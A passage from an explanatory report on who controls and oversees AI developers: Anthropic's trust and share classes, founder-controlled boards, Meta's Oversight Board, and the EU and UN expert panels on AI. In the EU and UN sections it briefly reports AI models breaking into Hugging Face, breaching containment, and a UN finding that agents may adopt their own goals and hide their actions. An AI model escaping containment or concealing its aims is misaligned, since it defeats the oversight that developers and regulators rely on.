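| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
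| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. The founders' company and the trust can therefore elect the whole board between them, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out. Investors no longer have a director of their own. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes or board elections.

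The seven co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they hold about a tenth of the company, judging by the other share counts in the article. Selling or giving away these shares doesn't weaken their control, because Class F keeps its 50.1% however much other stock Anthropic issues. The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If there is no majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Four founders who agree can therefore fill three seats on the board.

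Class F disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at Anthropic for 90 days, while Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once Class F is gone. According to KSL, the directors would also then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third would come up for election each year. Companies once used this arrangement to make hostile takeovers harder.

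The trust was created as an independent check, but it has also made it legally possible for the company's president, Daniela Amodei, to help choose directors, which its designers may not have intended. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a controlled company, and this status allowed it to put Amodei, who also chairs the board, on the nominating committee.

The directors elected by the trust have important roles. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director, according to KSL.

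Anthropic's business partners have few formal means of influencing any of this, but they can have influence without votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies the company with computing equipment, has offered to help it pay for it through financing, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on November 20. In 2023, Microsoft could put pressure on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit without having a vote on it. A supplier that Anthropic depends on for computing power might be able to do the same.

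### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's descriptions of the trust have always included a way to change it against the trustees' wishes, but the details have changed from one document to the next. Under the 2023 design, supermajorities of stockholders could do this. Anthropic said the required percentages would rise as the trust gained power, but gave no figures.

From November 2025, a year after the final stage of the trust's growth, the company's certificate included two ways to change the provisions that protected the trust, according to Longterm Wiki. One required the agreement of holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, and the other required 85% of all voting power. Investors would have needed to be nearly unanimous to use the second, while the first made the founders the obvious people to start any attempt to weaken the trust.

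By October 2026, as loops read it, the certificate no longer let shareholders override the trust. They could convert Class T into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. Any way to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The prospectus introduced another arrangement for the listed company. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the October version that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The prospectus should count for more than the older accounts because it describes the company as it now exists, and securities law makes Anthropic liable for false statements in it. On this reading, the founders can't remove the trust's powers alone, since they also need the votes attached to the employees' Class E shares. The public shareholders, who supplied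 most of the new money, have no say in the decision.

OpenAI's employees had this kind of power informally in 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring Altman back. Anthropic's employees have it under the company's legal documents. The founders cannot overrule the trust without staff support, but with it they can win a dispute without anyone having to resign. Employees' shares give them a financial reason to side with the founders in a dispute over a profitable product, although many of them joined a company that advertised its concern for safety.

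Accounts also differ on which decisions the trust itself can block. Days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block important decisions. The prospectus describes a narrower power, in which Class T stock carries no vote on general shareholder matters except the election and removal of the trust's directors, and the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. To stop one, it would have to persuade its directors to object, or replace them in time.

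Three agreements were still private on October 7, according to loops. The trust agreement contains the trust's rules. A voting agreement, to which the trust appears to be a party, might oblige it to elect directors in a particular way. An investors' rights agreement probably gave some powers to the investors' director. loops thought the listing might lead Anthropic to publish the first two, but argued that it should do so sooner. Two weeks later, Bilanz described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

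### Is the trust weak, slow or too strong?

Critics have argued since at least 2024 that the trust might be powerless, pointing to its secret terms. They said praise for the trust as a safeguard was premature if a supermajority could rewrite it and nobody outside knew how large that supermajority had to be or who held the votes. They also worried that the company and its large stockholders had the right to enforce the trust, which is supposed to restrain them.

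The second worry looks weaker than the first. Somebody has to be able to sue trustees who break the trust's rules, and a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to do it. A right to enforce the rules also doesn't include a right to give trustees orders. The right to enforce could still be a nuisance, because shareholders might sue trustees who they think have neglected the financial side of the balance the trust must strike.

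The designers presented the stockholders' power to override the trust as a deliberate protection, "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees", in the words of the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article. Anthropic gave a similar reason. It called the trust an experiment, said it was rare to get an experiment right at the first attempt, and was not yet ready to recommend the trust to others. The higher thresholds in later stages were meant to make changes harder as the company gained experience and the stakes rose.

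This defence was reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic was small and the trust could elect only one director, but it is weaker now. The override that survived the listing depends on the founders and employees, who know the company best but also have the most to lose personally if the trust interferes. An override controlled by people with no shares, or one that needed a court's approval, would also have let Anthropic correct a bad design.

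Anthropic defended the gradual start by arguing that young businesses work best with simple governance and need more checks as their effects on society grow. That argument explains the timetable for giving the trust its powers, but not the long delays after the trust had them. Directors elected by the trust held a majority for 38 days before the listing, which was too short a time to show whether they would vote differently from the others.

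Critics on the other side worry about shareholders. Fortune (2026) compared such structures with the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company formerly owned by Unilever. That board's decision to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory led several US states to sell almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds. The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". He called the arrangement ill-considered and said he had assumed nobody would copy it.

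Anthropic's trustees have less freedom than that, because they can replace four directors but can't run the business, and the founders and employees can overrule them. Each limit that answers Fried's objection also makes the trust less able to insist on something the founders and staff oppose. A trust that nobody could overrule would be a stronger check on Anthropic, but the quality of its trustees, who choose each other, would matter far more.

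There is little evidence about how the trust would behave in a serious dispute. Anthropic has never announced that the trust removed a director or elected one whom the company's managers opposed. The trustees and managers may have agreed about everything important, or the trustees may have avoided fights they expected to lose. The directors' minutes and the trust's correspondence might show which explanation is right, but they are private. Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters asked about the governance plan in October 2026, according to KSL.

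## Oversight bodies chosen by the company they oversee

Most large AI developers have no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust. A founder with special shares elects the board, and managers appoint the employees who review new models. These companies sometimes recruit outside advisers, but can usually ignore or dismiss them.

### Boards that a founder elects

Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind, has a class of shares with ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of these shares, which gives them just over half of all votes. They also sit on the board. A committee of outside directors proposes new members, but it has little reason to propose anyone the founders would reject.

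Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chair and chief executive, has about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the shares, so he can elect or remove any director alone. Proposals to give every share one vote regularly win most of the outside shareholders' votes but fail. Dina Powell McCormick joined the board that supervises Zuckerberg in April 2025, left that December, and became Meta's president a few weeks later. Anthropic's trust had a similar problem when Cuéllar, one of its trustees, took a job at the company.

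Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Before the merger, Musk was SpaceX's chief executive and held nearly four-fifths of its votes. xAI started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status, and the duties that come with it, in 2024.

None of the three had a board committee dedicated to AI safety when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared developers in 2025. In 2024, an investor asked Alphabet's shareholders to add AI to the audit committee's formal duties. The board opposed the proposal, and the founders' votes made its defeat almost certain.

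Regulators can limit a founder's control over a particular committee. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook (now Meta) to set up a privacy committee as part of a settlement over its handling of users' data. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and removing a member takes a supermajority vote. Nobody has imposed a similar rule for AI safety on Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX.

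### Councils of employees

At Google DeepMind, internal councils of senior staff review risky decisions. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and products against the company's principles, and the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Under Google's safety policy, these councils may review the plan for a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability.

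DeepMind's founders originally wanted outsiders involved in oversight. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board, but it never published a list of members. Elon Musk attended an early meeting of the board and later helped found OpenAI, a competitor. DeepMind then spent years asking for a legal structure that would give it more independence, but Google had rejected the request by 2021.

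Microsoft has had an internal advisory committee on AI ethics, called Aether, since 2017. It also has an Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for product teams, and a committee of its board of directors whose remit includes responsible AI. Microsoft and OpenAI also ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for the safety board's approval. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed it.

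Employees on an internal council know the models better than outsiders do and can see confidential results the same day. But managers set their pay, decide on their promotion, and can move them to other work. The council is therefore good at catching mistakes that the company wants to catch, but much less reliable when the chief executive already wants to launch.

### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

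Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, with eight members and plans for four meetings that year. It dissolved the council nine days later.

Most of the objections concerned Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her appointment, citing her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, because Google's staff had protested against military work the year before. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew within days of the announcement. Google then said the council couldn't function as intended.

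Google had a reason to include a conservative member, since a council drawn from only one side of politics would have persuaded few people on the other. But it chose the members privately and heard objections only after it published their names. By then it could either drop a member under pressure or keep one whom many of its staff rejected. A public call for nominations, or a comment period on a shortlist, would have raised the objections while Google could still address them. The council also had no charter or fixed terms, so Google could end it with one announcement.

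Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included academics and former police officers. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers.

A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive Rick Smith announced a plan to put Taser drones in schools. The plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Nine of the twelve members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

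Google's council failed because of who was on it, whereas Axon's mistake was in how it defined its board's role. Axon had chosen people willing to oppose the company, but they could only advise, and nothing obliged Smith to consult them before making an announcement. The resignations had more effect than the board's vote, but members can resign only once. Axon later created a new advisory council and again chose the members itself.

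### How Meta's Oversight Board is chosen

Facebook, now Meta, announced the first members of its Oversight Board in 2020. The board reviews decisions to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and its rulings bind Meta unless following them would break the law. Meta must respond publicly to the board's wider recommendations but need not accept them. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* counts it among the ethics boards of AI companies, though its job does not include judging whether Meta's AI models are safe.

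Facebook (now Meta) led the search for the first four co-chairs, using recruiters and a public website for recommendations, as the Oversight Board explained at the time. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (2019), the co-chairs and the company then interviewed and selected the other members together. The trustees of a separate legal trust formally appointed everyone. Meta stopped taking part in choosing members in April 2023, when the first terms ended, according to an Oversight Board update (2023). The board also settled on 26 members instead of the 40 it had expected.

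| Decision | First board | Since 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding candidates | Facebook, then Facebook and the co-chairs | A committee of sitting members |
| Choosing among them | Facebook and the co-chairs | Majority vote of the board |
| Formal appointment | Trustees | Trustees |
| Choosing the trustees | Facebook | Meta |

Under the current bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board (2025), a membership committee reviews coming vacancies and decides which regions and kinds of expertise the board lacks. Members must come from seven regions of the world. The committee considers names from the public website, interviews candidates and can hire a search firm. The whole board then votes on each candidate, and the trustees have 30 days to appoint or reject those who win a majority. The trustees can reject a candidate but cannot propose one, so Meta could not use friendly trustees to put its own choice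 on the board.

Oversight Board members serve three-year terms and can stay for up to nine years. Renewal is automatic for anyone who wants to continue and has fulfilled their contract, so members don't face the pressure that Anthropic's trustees may feel each year when their seats come up for a vote. The board chooses its co-chairs in much the same way as its members. *Oversight Board Leadership Update*, by Carozza and San Martín, announced that in April 2026 the members selected Khaled Mansour, a member since 2022, as co-chair and the trustees appointed him.

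The trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a ruling on content. The code disqualifies people who work for Meta, but it also disqualifies anyone involved in a matter that "creates a reputational risk to the board or its mission", which leaves the trustees some room for interpretation. A member whose criticism of Meta caused a scandal would have to rely on them to read that phrase narrowly.

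Meta's remaining influence over the board's membership therefore comes through the trustees. The trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2025), as amended in December 2025, allows up to six trustees, plus a corporate trustee that looks after the money. Meta appoints all of them and names the chair, whose vote breaks ties. Each earns $200,000 a year and the chair $220,000, adjusted for inflation.

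A trustee's first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term or the first twelve months of a later term. The December amendment doubled that twelve-month period from six. Together, the two periods make up half of a three-year term. Outside them, Meta can remove a trustee only after a formal complaint to law enforcement or a criminal case, although the other trustees can vote a colleague out at any time.

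This power matters for the decisions trustees make, such as whether to accept a candidate, remove a member or ask Meta for more money. It doesn't let Meta change a ruling, because trustees have no role in the board's cases.

### Money and scope

Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't punish an unwelcome ruling by taking back money it has already paid, but it alone decides whether to contribute more. It put in $130 million at the start, promised $150 million more in 2022, and in 2024 committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

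In May 2026, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced that Meta would fund the board through 2028. According to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*, the new payment was less than half the yearly sum Meta had promised two years earlier. Quartz (2026), citing Engadget, reported that Meta had paid only part of the money for 2028 because talks about the board's future were unresolved.

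Those talks covered the board's wish to work with AI companies. The trust's purpose is limited to "content governance" on online platforms. The board can therefore examine how Meta labels AI-generated images, but not whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Meta changed its approach to labelling in 2024, partly on the board's advice. The trustees can't widen the trust's purpose without Meta's consent, and Meta had not moved ahead with the plan by May 2026.

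Members have continued to argue for a larger role. In July the board published research suggesting that leading AI models might restrict free expression. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) described this as an attempt to extend the board's influence beyond Meta. In September the board member Suzanne Nossel drew lessons for AI from the board's experience in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026). On October 1 the board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The members know more than almost anyone about working as a company's appointed critics. They are also looking for new work while their only funder is paying less, which is a reason to judge their proposals on the details.

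### The panel that would have verified AGI

Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology that would shrink once OpenAI achieved AGI. At first, OpenAI's nonprofit board could decide when that had happened. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* emphasised that OpenAI could no longer settle the question alone.

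If the panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, OpenAI stood to gain a great deal of money at Microsoft's expense. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until AGI, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel's confirmation. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, how many there would be or what test they would apply. If the two had chosen the panel together, each could have rejected experts who favored the other, as opposing parties do when they pick arbitrators. Such a panel might have been fair to both companies, but neither had a reason to choose experts who would ask whether the technology was safe.

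In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said the process had not changed, according to Willison's history of the AGI clause. On April 27 they replaced the agreement. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause was gone. The panel lost its purpose six months after the companies agreed to it, and they had never named a member.

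### What a company gains and what it can give up

A company that picks the members of its own oversight body can choose people its staff will trust, and may get useful advice early, as Axon did on face recognition. Any company that listens can get these benefits. The company also benefits from the members' reputations as soon as it announces them, before they have reviewed anything, and it controls what they may review and when their work ends.

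Stronger designs make the company give up some of that control in advance. Meta's board has binding power over individual posts and secure terms for its members, both of which Axon's board lacked. *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, written by two of the board's members for Tech Policy Press, says companies should publish the decisions of such bodies, how they reach them and how the company responds. Publication lets outsiders notice when a company stops listening to its overseers. An article in Just Security argues instead that the board is flawed because the company created it, and that the public needs watchdogs independent of both companies and governments.

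In September 2026 the heads of several AI developers called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and practitioners responded with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluating organisations to keep full editorial control over their findings, have no other significant business with AI developers, and take no payment that depends on the result. They accept that a company will have to let evaluators in, and they want several organisations inside at once so that the company can't rely on a single friendly one.

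None of these protections requires a company to consult its overseers before it acts. Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme in January 2025, and its Oversight Board criticised the decision months later, urging the company to consider "potential adverse effects". A duty to consult would have to cover the largest decisions, which are the ones founders most want to make alone. Until a company accepts such a duty, its overseers' best protection may be being able to resign, as most of Axon's ethics board did.

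## Expert panels of the European Union and the United Nations

In 2026 the European Union and the United Nations each appointed a scientific panel on AI without giving developers a formal say in who was chosen. Both found the members through an open call, a public invitation to apply against published criteria. Governments did have a formal say, with much more room to bargain over names at the UN than in the EU.

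### How the EU divided the seats

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to create a scientific panel to help enforce the rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different kinds of task. The Commission set out the details in an implementing regulation in March 2025, after a committee of national officials approved it.

Under the regulation, the Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. The Commission can leave out a country that has no qualified applicant, or whose inclusion would leave the panel short of some kind of expertise.

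The rule on gender is weaker. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. Officials rarely have to declare two specialists equally qualified, so they can usually choose whether the rule applies.

National governments therefore influenced the size of each country's share before anyone applied, but had little influence afterwards over who was selected. Applicants could include a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise, which let governments support a preferred candidate. The statement was optional, however, and the Commission did not have to follow it.

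### The call and the long wait

In the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), published on June 16, officials invited applications until September 14. Applicants had to send a CV, a letter of up to two pages and a declaration of interests. They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- testing models
- assessing risk
- technical safeguards
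- misuse
- cyberattacks that use AI
- the developers' own security
- risks that emerge from the models themselves, such as deception or loss of control
- measuring the computing power that goes into training

All eight fields of expertise listed in the European Commission's call for panel members concern general-purpose models. The regulation also allowed for experts on equality, fundamental rights and particular industries, but the call mentioned rights only as a topic within testing and misuse. A human rights lawyer could still qualify by having studied AI models. The narrow list suits the panel's first job of helping to enforce the rules on those models. The officials who wrote the call also decided in advance which kinds of harm the panel would understand best.

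The Commission announced its choice eight and a half months after the deadline. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year from August 2025, until it gained full investigative powers. The Commission did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months of that period.

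### The sixty members

The European Commission lists 49 members from EU and EEA countries, one more than the minimum. Of these 30 countries, only Liechtenstein has no member. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each, and 16 countries have one.

Quotas like these shut out some strong candidates. A fourth German applicant could not get a seat, even if applicants from elsewhere were much weaker. But the quotas also mean that, for almost every country that has to apply the Act, the panel has a member who knows its institutions. This is useful because national regulators can ask the panel for help with their own investigations.

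The 11 members from outside the EEA include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two Americans, one of whom is Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. That job fell within the five years that applicants had to declare, but it did not disqualify him.

The Commission publishes members' declarations of interests while they serve. Members must report patents, consultancy work and research funding, including money that went to their institution. They need to report investments only above €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its votes, so a member with €9,000 in each of several AI developers could answer "no" to the question about shares. The Commission's AI Office also searches public information about applicants for conflicts. Anyone can check members in the same way using the published declarations, although the Commission asks search engines not to list them.

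The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) doubted that the Commission could manage conflicts of interest on the panel at all. ICCL argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies had spent years investing in think tanks and academia to gain indirect influence over regulators. It also warned that developers could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited a pharmaceuticals case in which this had happened. The risk of losing in court gives the Commission a reason to be strict about conflicts of interest even if no member does anything wrong.

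The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. The Commission makes the formal appointment. Both can serve a second term.

### What the EU panel can do and has done

After choosing the 60 members, the Commission also chooses which of them work on each task. It consults the chair, then can name a lead member, called the rapporteur, and two contributors. If the Commission obtains confidential documents from a developer for that task, only these three may see them. Officials who wanted a lenient opinion could look for three lenient experts among the 60. They have less control over work that members start themselves, such as a qualified alert, the panel's formal warning about a model.

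The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the model is capable enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes a model is that capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An alert needs 31 votes when the panel is at full strength. It allows the Commission to demand documents, test the model and request changes. The AI Office has two weeks to act on the alert or close it.

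Seven weeks after the Commission appointed the panel, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to discuss loss of control over models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

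The panel first met in person on November 23. Its members discussed the scope of their first work, which will cover model evaluations, manipulation, cyber risk, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Commission did not mention a qualified alert in its account of the meeting. Members may have seen little point in sending one when the AI Office was already questioning both companies.

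### A forum with seats for industry

The Commission appointed an Advisory Forum along with the panel and deliberately gave industry seats on the Forum. Article 67 of the AI Act requires the Forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, small and larger companies. The Forum advises the Commission and the member states on the whole Act but cannot issue alerts.

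The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications. They serve two-year terms, which can be renewed once. Five bodies also have permanent seats: the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency and three European standards organisations (FRA, 2026).

The scientific panel excludes people who work for AI companies, whereas the Forum admits them and relies on other members to argue with them. That works only if the two sides are roughly balanced. ECNL, a group that defends civil society organisations and has a member on the Forum, objected in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that only 36 of the 174 members, about a fifth, represent registered non-profits. That figure alone doesn't show whether the Forum is balanced, because many of its academics may also have no commercial interest.

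ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger. The Commission finished choosing members nine months after the call closed, so the Forum had no part in discussions in the first half of 2026 about guidelines on banned and high-risk AI systems or about changes to the Act. Companies could still lobby officials directly during those months, and they usually have more staff for this than charities do.

Members of the AI Act Advisory Forum elect their own leaders, while the scientific panel can only recommend its own. On November 16 the forum chose two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Nunes Santos, of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial ones.

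### Forty names for the General Assembly

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader subject than the EU panel but less power. It writes an annual report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and effects, along with shorter briefs, and does not cover military AI. No regulator has to respond to its findings. The General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, created the panel in August 2025 by adopting the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote.

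Under the resolution, the Secretary-General publishes an open call and recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them. The criteria are outstanding expertise, a range of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders. At most two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot apply. The Secretary-General must also give "due consideration" to member states' nominees.

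Negotiators argued over how much influence governments should have on the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to play a greater part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

An early UN General Assembly draft asked the Secretary-General to consider nominations from states and from others, and only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. A June 2025 draft made disclosure compulsory and added a limit of two members per nationality. The July 17 draft dropped state nominations and the nationality limit. The final resolution restored both, but not the reference to nominations from others. Anyone could still apply, but it named only governments as nominators for the Secretary-General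 to consider.

Secretary-General António Guterres opened the call in October 2025 and published 40 names on February 4, 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, Guterres said that the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates after an "independent review" by three UN bodies. Two of these, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, are agencies with their own heads. The third, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, is part of the Secretariat, which Guterres runs, so it was not independent of him. The statement did not explain how the three bodies chose the 40.

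The members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States, and close to half are women. According to the panel's *Panel Members*, the members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis all teach at American universities. They may know their home countries well, but a nationality quota is a rough way to secure a range of perspectives because it does not guarantee that members work in the regions they represent.

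### The vote and Ukraine's objection

The General Assembly voted on the list as a whole on February 12, eight days after Guterres published it. The United States had asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

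The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. AP (2026) reported that the United States also objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The complaint about transparency was partly fair, because the UN had published its call for candidates and its criteria but had not explained why it chose some candidates over others. The EU's rules do not require the Commission to publish such reasons for its own panel either.

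Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian state-owned bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Ukraine's representative said these links raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest". Ukraine could not vote against him alone on the list of 40, so it abstained.

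The list's supporters answered the critics in general terms. Mexico praised the "solid balance" of the members and the careful selection process, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. The EU, in a statement that Ukraine joined, reminded the members that they served in a personal capacity and urged them to uphold the panel's independence. The UN's account of the meeting includes no direct reply about Neznamov.

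Governments cannot formally instruct members who serve in a personal capacity, but they may still employ them. Other members besides Neznamov have official ties. For example, Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for Japan's government, and Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. A ban on all such ties would exclude many of the experts in countries where the state pays for most research. A published declaration from each member would at least let other governments judge how close the ties were.

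### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The resolution did not set out how the AI panel should reach conclusions, review drafts or handle conflicts of interest. A meeting of all member states decides such rules for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The UN's AI panel has to write its own, under two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs whom its members elect.

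This gives the AI panel more freedom as well as more work. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line and can hold up wording they dislike. Oweke points out that the AI panel can choose its own methods and decide how to deal with governments. Its members chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Bengio is also a member of the EU panel, and both panels assessed the same incident in 2026.

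Governments agreed more readily that technology companies should not influence the UN panel, but Oweke notes that four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. They are Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya. The EU's ban on current employees of AI providers would have kept all four off its panel. They can tell the other members how companies build and test their systems, but their employers could lose a great deal from an unfavourable report.

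By July 2026 the panel had published a preliminary report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised it for not establishing the panel's independence. The resolution required members to disclose conflicts of interest to the UN, but the report did not itemise them for the public, which some other scientific bodies do. The report named the panel's funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund backed by technology-sector wealth. It did not give the amounts, any conditions, or the split between money and in-kind support.

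The resolution made this dependence on donors likely by requiring the UN to support the panel within existing resources and inviting voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. All three donor governments also have nationals on the panel, although nothing suggests that anyone was given a seat in return for a contribution. Tucker and colleagues stress that the missing details are not evidence of capture. They want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government funds a particular piece of work.

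They also want to separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which is based in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office also helped to screen the candidates from whom Guterres selected the panel's experts. According to Oweke, member states had not wanted the office to run the secretariat alone and had turned instead to a working group of several UN bodies.

They also criticize how the choice of members affected the panel's work. They argue that the report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, while the harms of existing systems get less attention. They want the panel to explain how it ranks topics, though they do not doubt these members' integrity. Two weeks later OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which made the emphasis easier to defend but did not make up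 for the missing explanation.

The critics disclosed interests of their own. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, had received a grant from the Omidyar Network.

The panel had acknowledged some disagreement in its report, noting that "no member endorses every point". Its first thematic brief, published on September 21, did more to answer doubts about its independence. The panel summarised the brief, which covered the Hugging Face attack, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It said that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. That finding was uncomfortable for all developers, including those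 that employ panel members.

The panel produced the brief quickly, but Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the panel released this one unedited. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, while Google and Meta compete with it. The panel had published neither its members' interests nor rules on recusal, so readers could not tell whether members from those companies had helped to assess the attack.

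Four days later Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If members had declared these ties, as the resolution requires, the UN could have published them before a journalist did. The UN's acknowledgement does not show that the conflicts changed the brief.

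### Who screens and who decides

| | EU Scientific Panel | EU Advisory Forum | UN panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
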